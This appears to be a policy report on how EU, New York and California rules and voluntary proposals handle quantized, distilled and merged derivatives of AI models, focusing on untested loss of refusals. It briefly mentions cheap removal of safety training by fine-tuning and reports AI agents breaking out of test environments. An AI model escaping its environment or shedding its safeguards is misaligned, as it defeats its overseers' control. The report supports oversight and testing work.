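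In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive promised that the hub would remain open to every model builder and would not require NVIDIA's hardware (Huang, 2026). He also wrote that the company could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he announced no plans to test derivatives or verify which models they came from. NVIDIA contributes more open models and data to the hub than anyone else, and it publishes quantized builds of other companies' models. NVIDIA would therefore have a conflict of interest if the hub began to test builds, although outsiders could check the results if the hub published its prompts and methods.

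Hugging Face could improve its records without giving uploaders more work. Willison reports that the team behind llama.cpp, a leading quantization program, has joined the company, which also runs the site where people share quantized models. The program could write the original model's hash, its own version and all the settings into every new file. The site could then list the original model automatically, and testers would know which model to test alongside the quantized version.

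## The European Union's rules for modified models

With better records, a tester would know which original to compare a build with, but few quantizers are likely to run that comparison unless they have to, and the European Union's rules for AI models don't require it. The EU's AI Act places nearly all the safety duties for a model on the company that trained it, and a volunteer who only rounds the weights takes on none of them. The Act does cover a developer's own quantized builds, but a voluntary code that many developers have signed lets them skip some checks on a build that seems no more dangerous than an earlier model.

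### Who owes what

The Act distinguishes models from systems, which are products such as chatbots that contain a model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations also poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that only the most advanced models make possible.

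| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A company that trains and releases a language model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| The same, with systemic risk | A company with one of the most advanced models | All of the above, plus evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights |
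| Downstream modifier | A volunteer who quantizes somebody else's model | None as a model provider, unless the change is very large |
| Provider of a system | A company that sells a chatbot based on somebody else's model | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content |
| Deployer | An employer or clinic that uses the chatbot | Label deepfakes, and label some texts on matters of public interest |

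The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* describes the duties in the last two rows, most of which began in August 2026. Stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will start in December 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these stricter rules.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems may do more to ensure that derivatives are tested than its rules on models. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market, and that system contains one particular build of the model. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If those instructions named the build, a deployer who swapped in a smaller one would be violating them.

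Most uses are not high-risk, though. The clinic in the earlier example, which builds an appointment assistant on a hosted model, would probably be both the assistant's provider and deployer. Its main duty would be to tell patients they are talking to an AI, and it would not have to find out which build the host runs.

The clinic may not receive any documentation from the model's developer either. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not document it for regulators or for companies that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk. A licence that makes very large companies ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does, would not qualify as free and open-source. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2025, which include Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek R1.

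### One third of the original training

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the change uses more than a third of the computing operations that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how many operations that training took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

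Suppose a volunteer quantizes a model with 70 billion weights and systemic risk, and uses 128 passages of 2,048 tokens as calibration data, or 262,144 tokens in total. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so calibration takes

2 × 70 billion × 262,144 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations

The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the volunteer has used roughly a hundred-millionth of that. The Commission's formula for training counts six operations per weight and token, because training also involves a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. Even by that formula, calibration would use only a thirty-millionth of the threshold. Rounding adds some operations, but far too few to bring the total near the threshold.

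The table compares this with two larger changes to a model of the same size. The distillation row assumes 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used, averaging 5,000 tokens each, and three passes through the data.

| Change | Operations | How many times larger a third of 10²⁵ is | How many times larger a third of 10²³ is |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibration on 262,144 tokens | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 91 million | 910,000 |
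| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 790,000 | 7,900 |
| Distillation on 12 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 660 | 7 |

A third party who only quantizes a model therefore does not become its provider. This covers a host that quantizes a model to save money and Ollama when it converts models for its library. Hugging Face does not become a provider by hosting files either, because the Commission treats the company that developed and uploaded a model as the provider.

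The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. By the Commission's formula, training Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens took Meta 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold, a third of that, is about 400 times what DeepSeek's distillation would have needed under the assumptions above, yet distillation made DeepSeek's student models considerably better at mathematics and programming. Removing a model's refusals can take ten minutes and uses far less computing than the threshold.

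The Commission could still decide that a change below the threshold was significant, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. But the Commission gives modifiers less reason to expect this on its public question-and-answer page, where it says they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and names the one-third test as the condition.

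The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including ordinary quantization. This expectation is reasonable for dangerous capability, which a worst-case test can cover, but less so for refusals, since the developer has never seen most of the builds.

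A modifier who crosses the threshold has limited duties for an ordinary model, such as documenting the change and any new training data. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

### How the Act treats a developer's own builds

The legal consequences are different when the original developer quantizes a model. The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as one model because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its first large training run and includes everything the developer later does to it, before or after release. A developer's own 4-bit version therefore counts as the same model. It keeps the model's systemic-risk status whatever its file size, and the developer's continuous risk assessment has to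 cover it.

The duties that apply to a file could therefore depend on who made it. When NVIDIA converted DeepSeek V4 Pro to NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, it was a downstream modifier with no duties as a model provider, assuming it did not act on DeepSeek's behalf. If DeepSeek had made an identical file, it would have been a version of DeepSeek's own model.

Developers who follow the transparency part of the voluntary code also have to update their documentation when they release a new version of a model, and keep the earlier documents (European Commission (2025)). The European Commission's form has fields for the names of all public versions and for evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash. The form marks the hash as information for regulators only, although companies that build on the model could use it to check which file they have.

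Distilled models are harder to classify. A student that a developer trains from one of its own existing models looks like a version of that model, but it may be a new model if it has its own large training run. The guidelines do not settle the question. The classification matters because developers counting operations towards the 10²⁵ threshold include those used to generate private training answers, even answers they discard, but not those that trained the teacher.

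Suppose training a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, generating the student's training answers took 10²³, and training the student on them took 2 × 10²⁴. The student's total is 2.1 × 10²⁴, about a fifth of the threshold. A student could therefore have much of its teacher's skill without being presumed to pose systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it.

For merged models, the total includes the operations used to train the weights that were merged. The guidelines do not specify how this fits with the one-third test. A hobbyist who averaged two models on a laptop could become a provider if the second model's training counted as part of the modification, but almost no one who merges models would become a provider if only the averaging counted.

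### When a build can skip some checks

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter along with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

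Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
2. Its scores on light benchmarks, both of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk, are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
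3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that the developer could reasonably foresee materially raising the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

The reference model has normally been through the Code's full risk assessment. But a developer can also use a model that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare a new build with a model that nobody had assessed under the Code.

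In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a developer can compare its quantized build with its own original checkpoint. If the build qualifies, the developer does not have to:

- commission an independent external evaluation of it;
- give outside evaluators free access to it after release;
- update its report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, every six months if nothing else requires it;
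- publish a summary of that report.

Developers must still do their own testing under the exemption. But the Code lets them reuse earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so a developer who believes rounding has changed nothing important may test very little.

A quantized build will often qualify because it has the same knowledge as the original or slightly less, can be misused in the same ways, and rarely scores higher on capability tests. The third condition is the weak point. A quantized build can refuse less often than the original even when its capability scores stay level, and a developer who never compares refusals will not know of any difference.

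Suppose two developers make identical 4-bit builds. One tests the original and the build on the same 625 prompts and finds that the build complies with harmful requests 5 percentage points more often. The other runs only the capability benchmarks. Because the rule asks developers to explain only "known" differences, the first has to explain why this one doesn't materially raise the risk, while the second can claim the exemption without explaining anything.

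Other parts of the Code reduce this incentive. The developer has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and published audits could give reasonable grounds to suspect a problem even if nobody has tested the build itself. The developer also has to include its justification in its report to the AI Office, which can challenge it. But the clearest drops in refusals so far have been in small models, so a developer with a much larger model could argue that those results are weak evidence about its own. None of these provisions explicitly requires the developer to compare the build's refusals with the original model's before claiming the exemption.

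A small change to the wording of the third condition would fix this by requiring the build to pass a paired refusal test like Kaya's. The test would cost a company with a frontier model very little.

### Clauses that favour testing each version

Several other clauses in the Code give the AI Office grounds to expect tests of quantized builds. Measure 7.1 requires the developer's report to describe every version on the market, including differences in safeguards and systemic risks. A developer can't describe those differences properly without measuring them. Measure 7.3 adds a comparison of test scores across versions. Under the Code's glossary, a risk assessment covers widely used versions as well as the most advanced ones, so a developer can't leave out a popular 4-bit build just because it is weaker.

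Appendix 3.2 requires tests that match the expected use of the model. Its examples include the tools and surrounding software that users will have, but not the number of bits per weight. Still, if a company serves most of its customers an 8-bit version, testing only the 16-bit version probably would not match their use.

The most relevant part is Appendix 3.3, which requires developers to test how well their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and to consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The more the case for release relies on the safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. If a developer argues that a model is acceptable because it refuses to help with weapons, a version that refuses less often undermines that argument, and the developer should test it. If the model could not help much even without refusals, the developer can reasonably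 test less.

When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for releasing it, Measure 7.6 requires a new full assessment before the changed version goes on the market. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the change is material, and that judgement depends on what it has measured.

Under these clauses, information goes mainly to the AI Office, which receives the report without redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A volunteer who wants to compare a new build with the original would probably not find the prompt-by-prompt results in that summary.

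### The case for judging by capability

The exemption makes more sense given the risks the Code addresses. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", and the Code requires every signatory to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. For the first two especially, a slightly weaker copy of an open-weight model adds little danger, since attackers can use the original. Requiring another external evaluation of every such copy would take up scarce experts' time.

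This argument is weaker for closed models. An attacker who can reach a model only through the developer's website cannot fine-tune away its refusals, so those refusals provide protection. If the developer switches to a cheaper quantized version that refuses less often, the attacker can get help that the original model would have refused, even if the new version's capability scores are slightly lower. The exemption should therefore be harder to claim for a closed model whose safety case depends on refusals.

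Capability is also a less complete guide to the other two risks, because whether a model manipulates people or resists correction depends partly on its propensities. The Code lists such propensities, along with discriminatory bias, among the possible sources of systemic risk. None of the audits described earlier tested whether rounding affects manipulation or resistance to correction, so there is little evidence either way.

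The chapter does not cover the models with the clearest damage. The Commission estimated the training compute of several language models with up to 3.8 billion weights, and the largest figure was 6.5 × 10²³ operations, about a fifteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The five builds that lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's audit came from models in this size range. The chapter does not require their developers to test the originals for systemic risk, let alone the quantized copies. The harm from one such build is small and local, so stretching the idea of systemic risk to cover it would be a mistake. A separate, much lighter rule would suit these models better.

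### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. By February 2026 there were 29, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and that Meta refused to sign any of the Code. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that had not signed by January 2026.

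The Code's clauses on versions therefore do not bind the developers of the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, on which many of the derivatives in this report are based. Those companies must still comply with the Act by other means. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models over time. For derivatives, such requests could be as useful as the Code.

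The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes one set of requests about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It mentions no questions about quantized or distilled versions, though questions about monitoring could cover them.

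*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall would work for a closed model, but not for downloaded copies of an open-weight model or the builds people had made from those copies. The Commission is also setting up secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It could use them to test an original model and its most popular quantized version side by side.

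Companies that build products on a model can now complain to the Commission if they suspect its provider has broken the rules. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that this channel covers only the duties of model providers. If a supplier served a company a badly quantized copy of somebody else's model, the company could not use this channel against the supplier, because the supplier would not count as the model's provider.

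The rules on modified models have changed little since 2025. The Digital Omnibus mainly moved deadlines and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's question-and-answer page still included the one-third test in April 2026. Mondaq dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own text is dated 18 July 2025, so the later date is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a revision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

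Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticises the AI Office's position more broadly, arguing that developers still partly set the criteria by which the office judges them and don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The choice of which version to test, and at how many bits, would belong on that list. The AI Office doesn't have to wait for this list, because it can already request the documents it needs to check compliance. For models with systemic risk, it could ask which file produced each safety result and whether the developer had compared that file's refusals with those of the versions it serves.

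## New York's RAISE Act: distilled models included, then removed

The EU's guidelines leave open whether a model that a developer distils from its own larger one counts as a new model. New York's legislature answered that question for the largest companies in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act classed the most expensively trained models as frontier models, along with some models distilled from them. An amendment removed the clause on distilled models nine months later.

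### What the clause covered

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of that kind, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Training counted as distillation only if it gave the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities" to those of the larger one.

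The duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act.

The $5 million floor was also high. Suppose a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that price:

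- 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million, which fits the act's $100 million threshold;
- $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations;
- distilling a 70-billion-weight student on DeepSeek's scale, at the 5.0 × 10²¹ operations estimated earlier, costs about $7,000.

The clause would therefore not have covered cheap distillation like that used to make the smaller models distilled from R1. In effect, it targeted frontier companies that train a smaller model at length on their largest model's answers.

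### Three versions of the act

The bill changed twice, and the second change is better known. The table compares the first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the signed act and the amendment, the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). "Critical harm" means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

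| Provision | As introduced, March 2025 | As signed, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled models | All those made from a frontier model | Those costing over $5 million in compute | No clause |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account of how tests consider modified models | Yes | Yes | No |
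| Test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public report on substantially modified versions | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 5% of compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |

The signed act requires only a yearly review by the developer itself. Legislators dropped the audit before they passed the bill, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports. Two law firm articles, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, wrongly describe the audit as part of the signed act. Cooley seems to have compared the amendment with the bill as introduced.

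Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original act was due to take effect after 90 days, on 19 March, so the distillation clause was nominally in force for about a week. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why the clause went

Hochul signed the original only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected in her memo that it put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had first proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Legislators then negotiated some stricter provisions back in, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15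 days in California.

Industry groups gave similarly general reasons. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce the "patchwork" of state rules. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* also objected to a patchwork, and argued that the act would punish developers for criminals' use of their models and create liability for ill-defined misuses.

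None of these objections is about distillation. The clause probably disappeared because SB 53 had no equivalent, not because anybody had argued that distilled models were safe enough to leave out. But Hochul's point about specificity does apply to the clause. The act never said how close a student's capabilities had to be to its teacher's to count as "similar", so a developer could have argued that a student well behind its teacher fell outside the definition.

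Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues report in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that some safety advocates said the changes considerably watered down the act. According to MultiState, the final law doesn't cover distilled models, and it lacks the earlier version's higher fines and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

The act also lost two less noticed requirements that matter at least as much for derivatives. First, the signed act required a developer to describe how it tested whether somebody could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This came close to requiring a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Second, the developer had to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat its tests. It did not have to publish these records, but they would hardly have met that standard without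 identifying the file tested.

### What the two laws still count

In both states, a frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever it cost. The total includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model counts as a frontier model.

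Few of the models behind the derivatives discussed so far come close to the threshold. Training Llama 3.3 70B took about a sixteenth of the compute required to meet it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 did not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI had found them much easier to jailbreak than comparable American ones. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must report every year on whether the definitions need updating, which gives the state a yearly chance to reconsider distilled models.

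A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report covers details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a 4-bit version that gave more biased advice would not meet the definition.

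Neither New York's law nor California's defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute has nearly the same wording as New York's. JD Supra's *California SB 53* therefore advises companies to define substantial modification in their internal policies.

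### Which derivatives would count

The amended act mentions neither quantization nor distillation, so most answers depend on how one reads the general terms.

| Change | What the text provides | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| A developer quantizes its own frontier model | New report if "substantially modified" | Still a frontier model, but the developer can usually decide that no report is due |
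| A developer distils its frontier model into a new, smaller one | Counts operations used to train and modify the model | Not covered unless the student's own total passes 10²⁶ |
| A developer prunes its frontier model and trains what is left | Counts the original training run and later changes | Still a frontier model |
| An outsider quantizes or fine-tunes the model | A frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations | No duty for the outsider |

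As under the EU's Code, a developer can reasonably argue that quantization changes the model too little to matter, unless its case for release relies on the model's refusals. But if a framework defines substantial modification only by capability, a drop in refusals would not count as one, and neither law forbids such a definition.

Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and its distilled student took 2 × 10²⁵. The student's total is twice the EU threshold but only a fifth of the American one. The law's text gives little support for counting the teacher's training too, even though the student's skills come from it. The law counts the original training run and changes to "a preceding foundation model", and a student that starts from fresh weights is not a changed version of its teacher. New York's removal of an explicit distillation clause also suggests that the teacher's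 training does not count, and MultiState concludes that the law does not cover distilled models.

A pruned model contains its parent's weights, so the parent's operations would most likely count. Two equally capable small models from the same company could therefore have different legal status because the company made them differently. The signed act would have reduced that difference, at least for distilled models that cost more than $5 million.

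The law is clearer for companies that did not develop the original model. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model. On a plain reading, the original developer's operations do not count toward another company's total, and fine-tuning on that scale would cost more than $100 million at the price assumed above. DWT notes that companies that only use, license or host other people's models are not frontier developers either. A host that rounds a frontier model to 4 bits to save money would therefore not have to file a report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, which also put duties on computing providers and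 auditors.

Neither law requires the developer to state which file it tested, even when a report is due. Some developers do so anyway. In its model card for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI states that the results come from the "final deployed checkpoint" unless otherwise noted, though this doesn't specify the number of bits at which the company serves the model. New York and California also ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule if it published results for a 16-bit model while serving a version it knew to be more dangerous.

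New York has a simpler way to close the gap. The amended act lets the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements, a power that California's agency lacks. The department could ask developers to state in every report which version of a model they tested and at what precision, without new legislation.

### Incidents involving altered models

New York requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. It is unclear whether an altered copy held by someone else still counts as one of the developer's models.

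Hochul wrote in a December 2025 memo that a report on a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. That is a sensible allowance for downloaded copies, but the memo is not law, and the amendment contains no clause on third-party modifications. Hochul also added "if any" when mentioning such reports, which leaves open whether developers have to file them.

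The definition of an incident excludes most of what can go wrong with a derivative. One category covers unauthorised modification of a model's weights, but only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a person who fine-tunes an open-weight model normally has the developer's permission. Another requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. If someone who quantizes models found that a popular build had stopped refusing requests for help with weapons, that serious fault would not be a reportable incident before anyone was harmed. Members of the public can use the state's reporting channel, but only for incidents that meet the same definition.

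### What the six companies' auditors will examine

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump that promised a partial version of the independent audit New York's legislators dropped in 2025. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main terms. Each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

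On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord's published terms do not specify which version of a model the auditors will examine. The auditors are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", so they will be auditing a company's procedures more than any model file. An auditor could find the procedures in good order even if no one had compared a quantized version with its original. In its December statement, quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White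 House describes a broader job for the auditor, to "monitor model safety", but does not mention versions. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

The accord calls for companies to monitor their models "during training and deployment". An auditor could reasonably take this to include the compressed versions that customers use, and the companies could write that reading into the minimum standards due in January. They would also have to decide whether a company's models include versions it builds from another company's model. Nvidia, which signed the accord, publishes quantized builds of other companies' models. The terms refer only to each company's own "models", which leaves unclear whether a build made from DeepSeek's weights is one of Nvidia's.

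## Proposals to label and retest derivatives

Laws in Europe and the United States put most safety duties on the developers of the largest models, so volunteers, hubs and hosts can usually publish derivatives without testing them. Several groups have proposed voluntary labels and tests that could fill this gap. They mostly agree that a safety result applies only to the version tested, but few specify which changes should require a new test, and they say little about what should happen to a version that fails.

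### A safety card for one release

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard safety card for open-weight models. The card would cover where the model came from, how its developer trained it to behave safely, how it responded to harmful requests, and what nobody has tested. The developer would report results for direct harmful requests, reworded ones, role play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, along with the number of prompts, the judge and the date.

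The results apply "only to this specific release". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model has to update or replace the card. Distillation, merging and further safety training require a new evaluation, while fine-tuning requires at least a spot check. People who make derivatives may refer to the parent's card but may not copy it word for word.

The model card for DeepSeek's distilled Llama would also list R1 as the teacher model, which Hugging Face's tags leave out. It would specify whether R1 shaped the distilled model's skills, style or refusals.

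Quantization does not appear on the card. Someone who uploads a quantized build is redistributing the model, and the card recommends testing "even if modifications seem minor", so a careful uploader would probably run a test. But another instruction requires a new evaluation only after "significant modifications", which Chae and colleagues do not define, and an uploader could reasonably decide that quantization is not significant. The card also has no fields for bit width, method, calibration data or a hash, so a 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy would be listed with the same parameter count and training compute, and perhaps the same name. Adding quantization to the list of changes, with those four fields, would fix this.

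Chae and colleagues make benchmark scores optional because they consider a model's origins more important. That priority suits distilled models better than quantized ones, since a record of origins would not have exposed Patodiya's broken files. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) proposes that model cards report, with confidence intervals, how often a model complies with harmful requests in each subject area. This would be more useful for comparing builds. The paper's researchers plan to compare full-precision models with Q4_K_M builds on their 140 test scenarios.

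### What 500 model cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all the models (498) had a card, and 425 named a licence. Chae and colleagues counted 376 as having safety-specific content, but only 106 referred to a policy on acceptable use. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Documentation varied mainly by developer. Meta and Google used more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

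The figure of 376 is probably too high. The survey searched for keywords, many of them ordinary words. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a card advertising "coding capabilities" would count as mentioning these risks. That may be why this category appeared in 256 cards and bias in only 183. The survey therefore supports the complaint that cards lack safety information, but it doesn't measure how much is missing. It also doesn't report derivatives separately, so it can't show how often a derivative's card includes results for the derivative itself.

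Chae and colleagues propose a redrafted version of Apache 2.0, the most common licence in their sample, that would require anyone who passes on a changed model to state the change in its model card. This could reach volunteers whom the EU and American laws leave out, but it would not require them to test anything. Enforcement would be difficult because courts may decide that copyright doesn't protect model weights. Models already released under the old licence would keep its terms.

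### Access by tier

Toh and Jain propose a Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), which goes further than labels. They expect the gap between tested and deployed models to widen with each generation of derivatives. Their evidence comes from cases where people deliberately removed safety training, including one where this was done to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200. It therefore applies mainly to fine-tuned models, not to ordinary quantized copies.

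MAIAM would limit who can obtain a model. Tier 1 is for learning and allows anonymous downloads. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and identity checks for the more capable models. Tier 3 is for frontier models, whose weights nobody could download. Each system gets a tier from 1 to 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S), and its overall tier is the highest of the four:

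T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a small model is in Tier 1 on every measure. Somebody quantizes it and offers it as an agent that acts alone for long periods. Its autonomy and intended use would then both be in Tier 3, so T = max(1, 3, 1, 3) = 3, although the model is no more capable than before. Toh and Jain do not specify who would have to notice the change and reassign the model.

Developers would declare a model's purpose and supply evidence of its safety, including whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Toh and Jain prefer that independent bodies, such as national safety institutes, check that evidence and set the tiers. The proposal assigns hubs no explicit duties, though they would presumably have to run the registration and identity checks for Tier 2 downloads.

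The plan would help least with the small models whose refusals fell the most in Kadadekar's audit, because they would fall in Tier 1, where MAIAM imposes almost no controls. Toh and Jain accept this because a small model can do only limited harm. Limited harm is a good reason to leave downloads open, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of the builds.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) disputes the value of restricting downloads at all. It cites a study that compromised a closed model's safety training with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain rightly reply that a company can detect such an attack on its own service and cut off the customer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favours tiers, but would base each release on a rigorous risk assessment. It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model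 openly.

### A draft standard and an existing benchmark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more detailed template in July 2026, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The guidance sets few requirements, but one is valuable for derivatives. A conforming document must give readers enough information to tell whether a given model is the one it describes. For quantized files, a name like "Q4_K_M" would arguably not be enough, since files with that label can differ.

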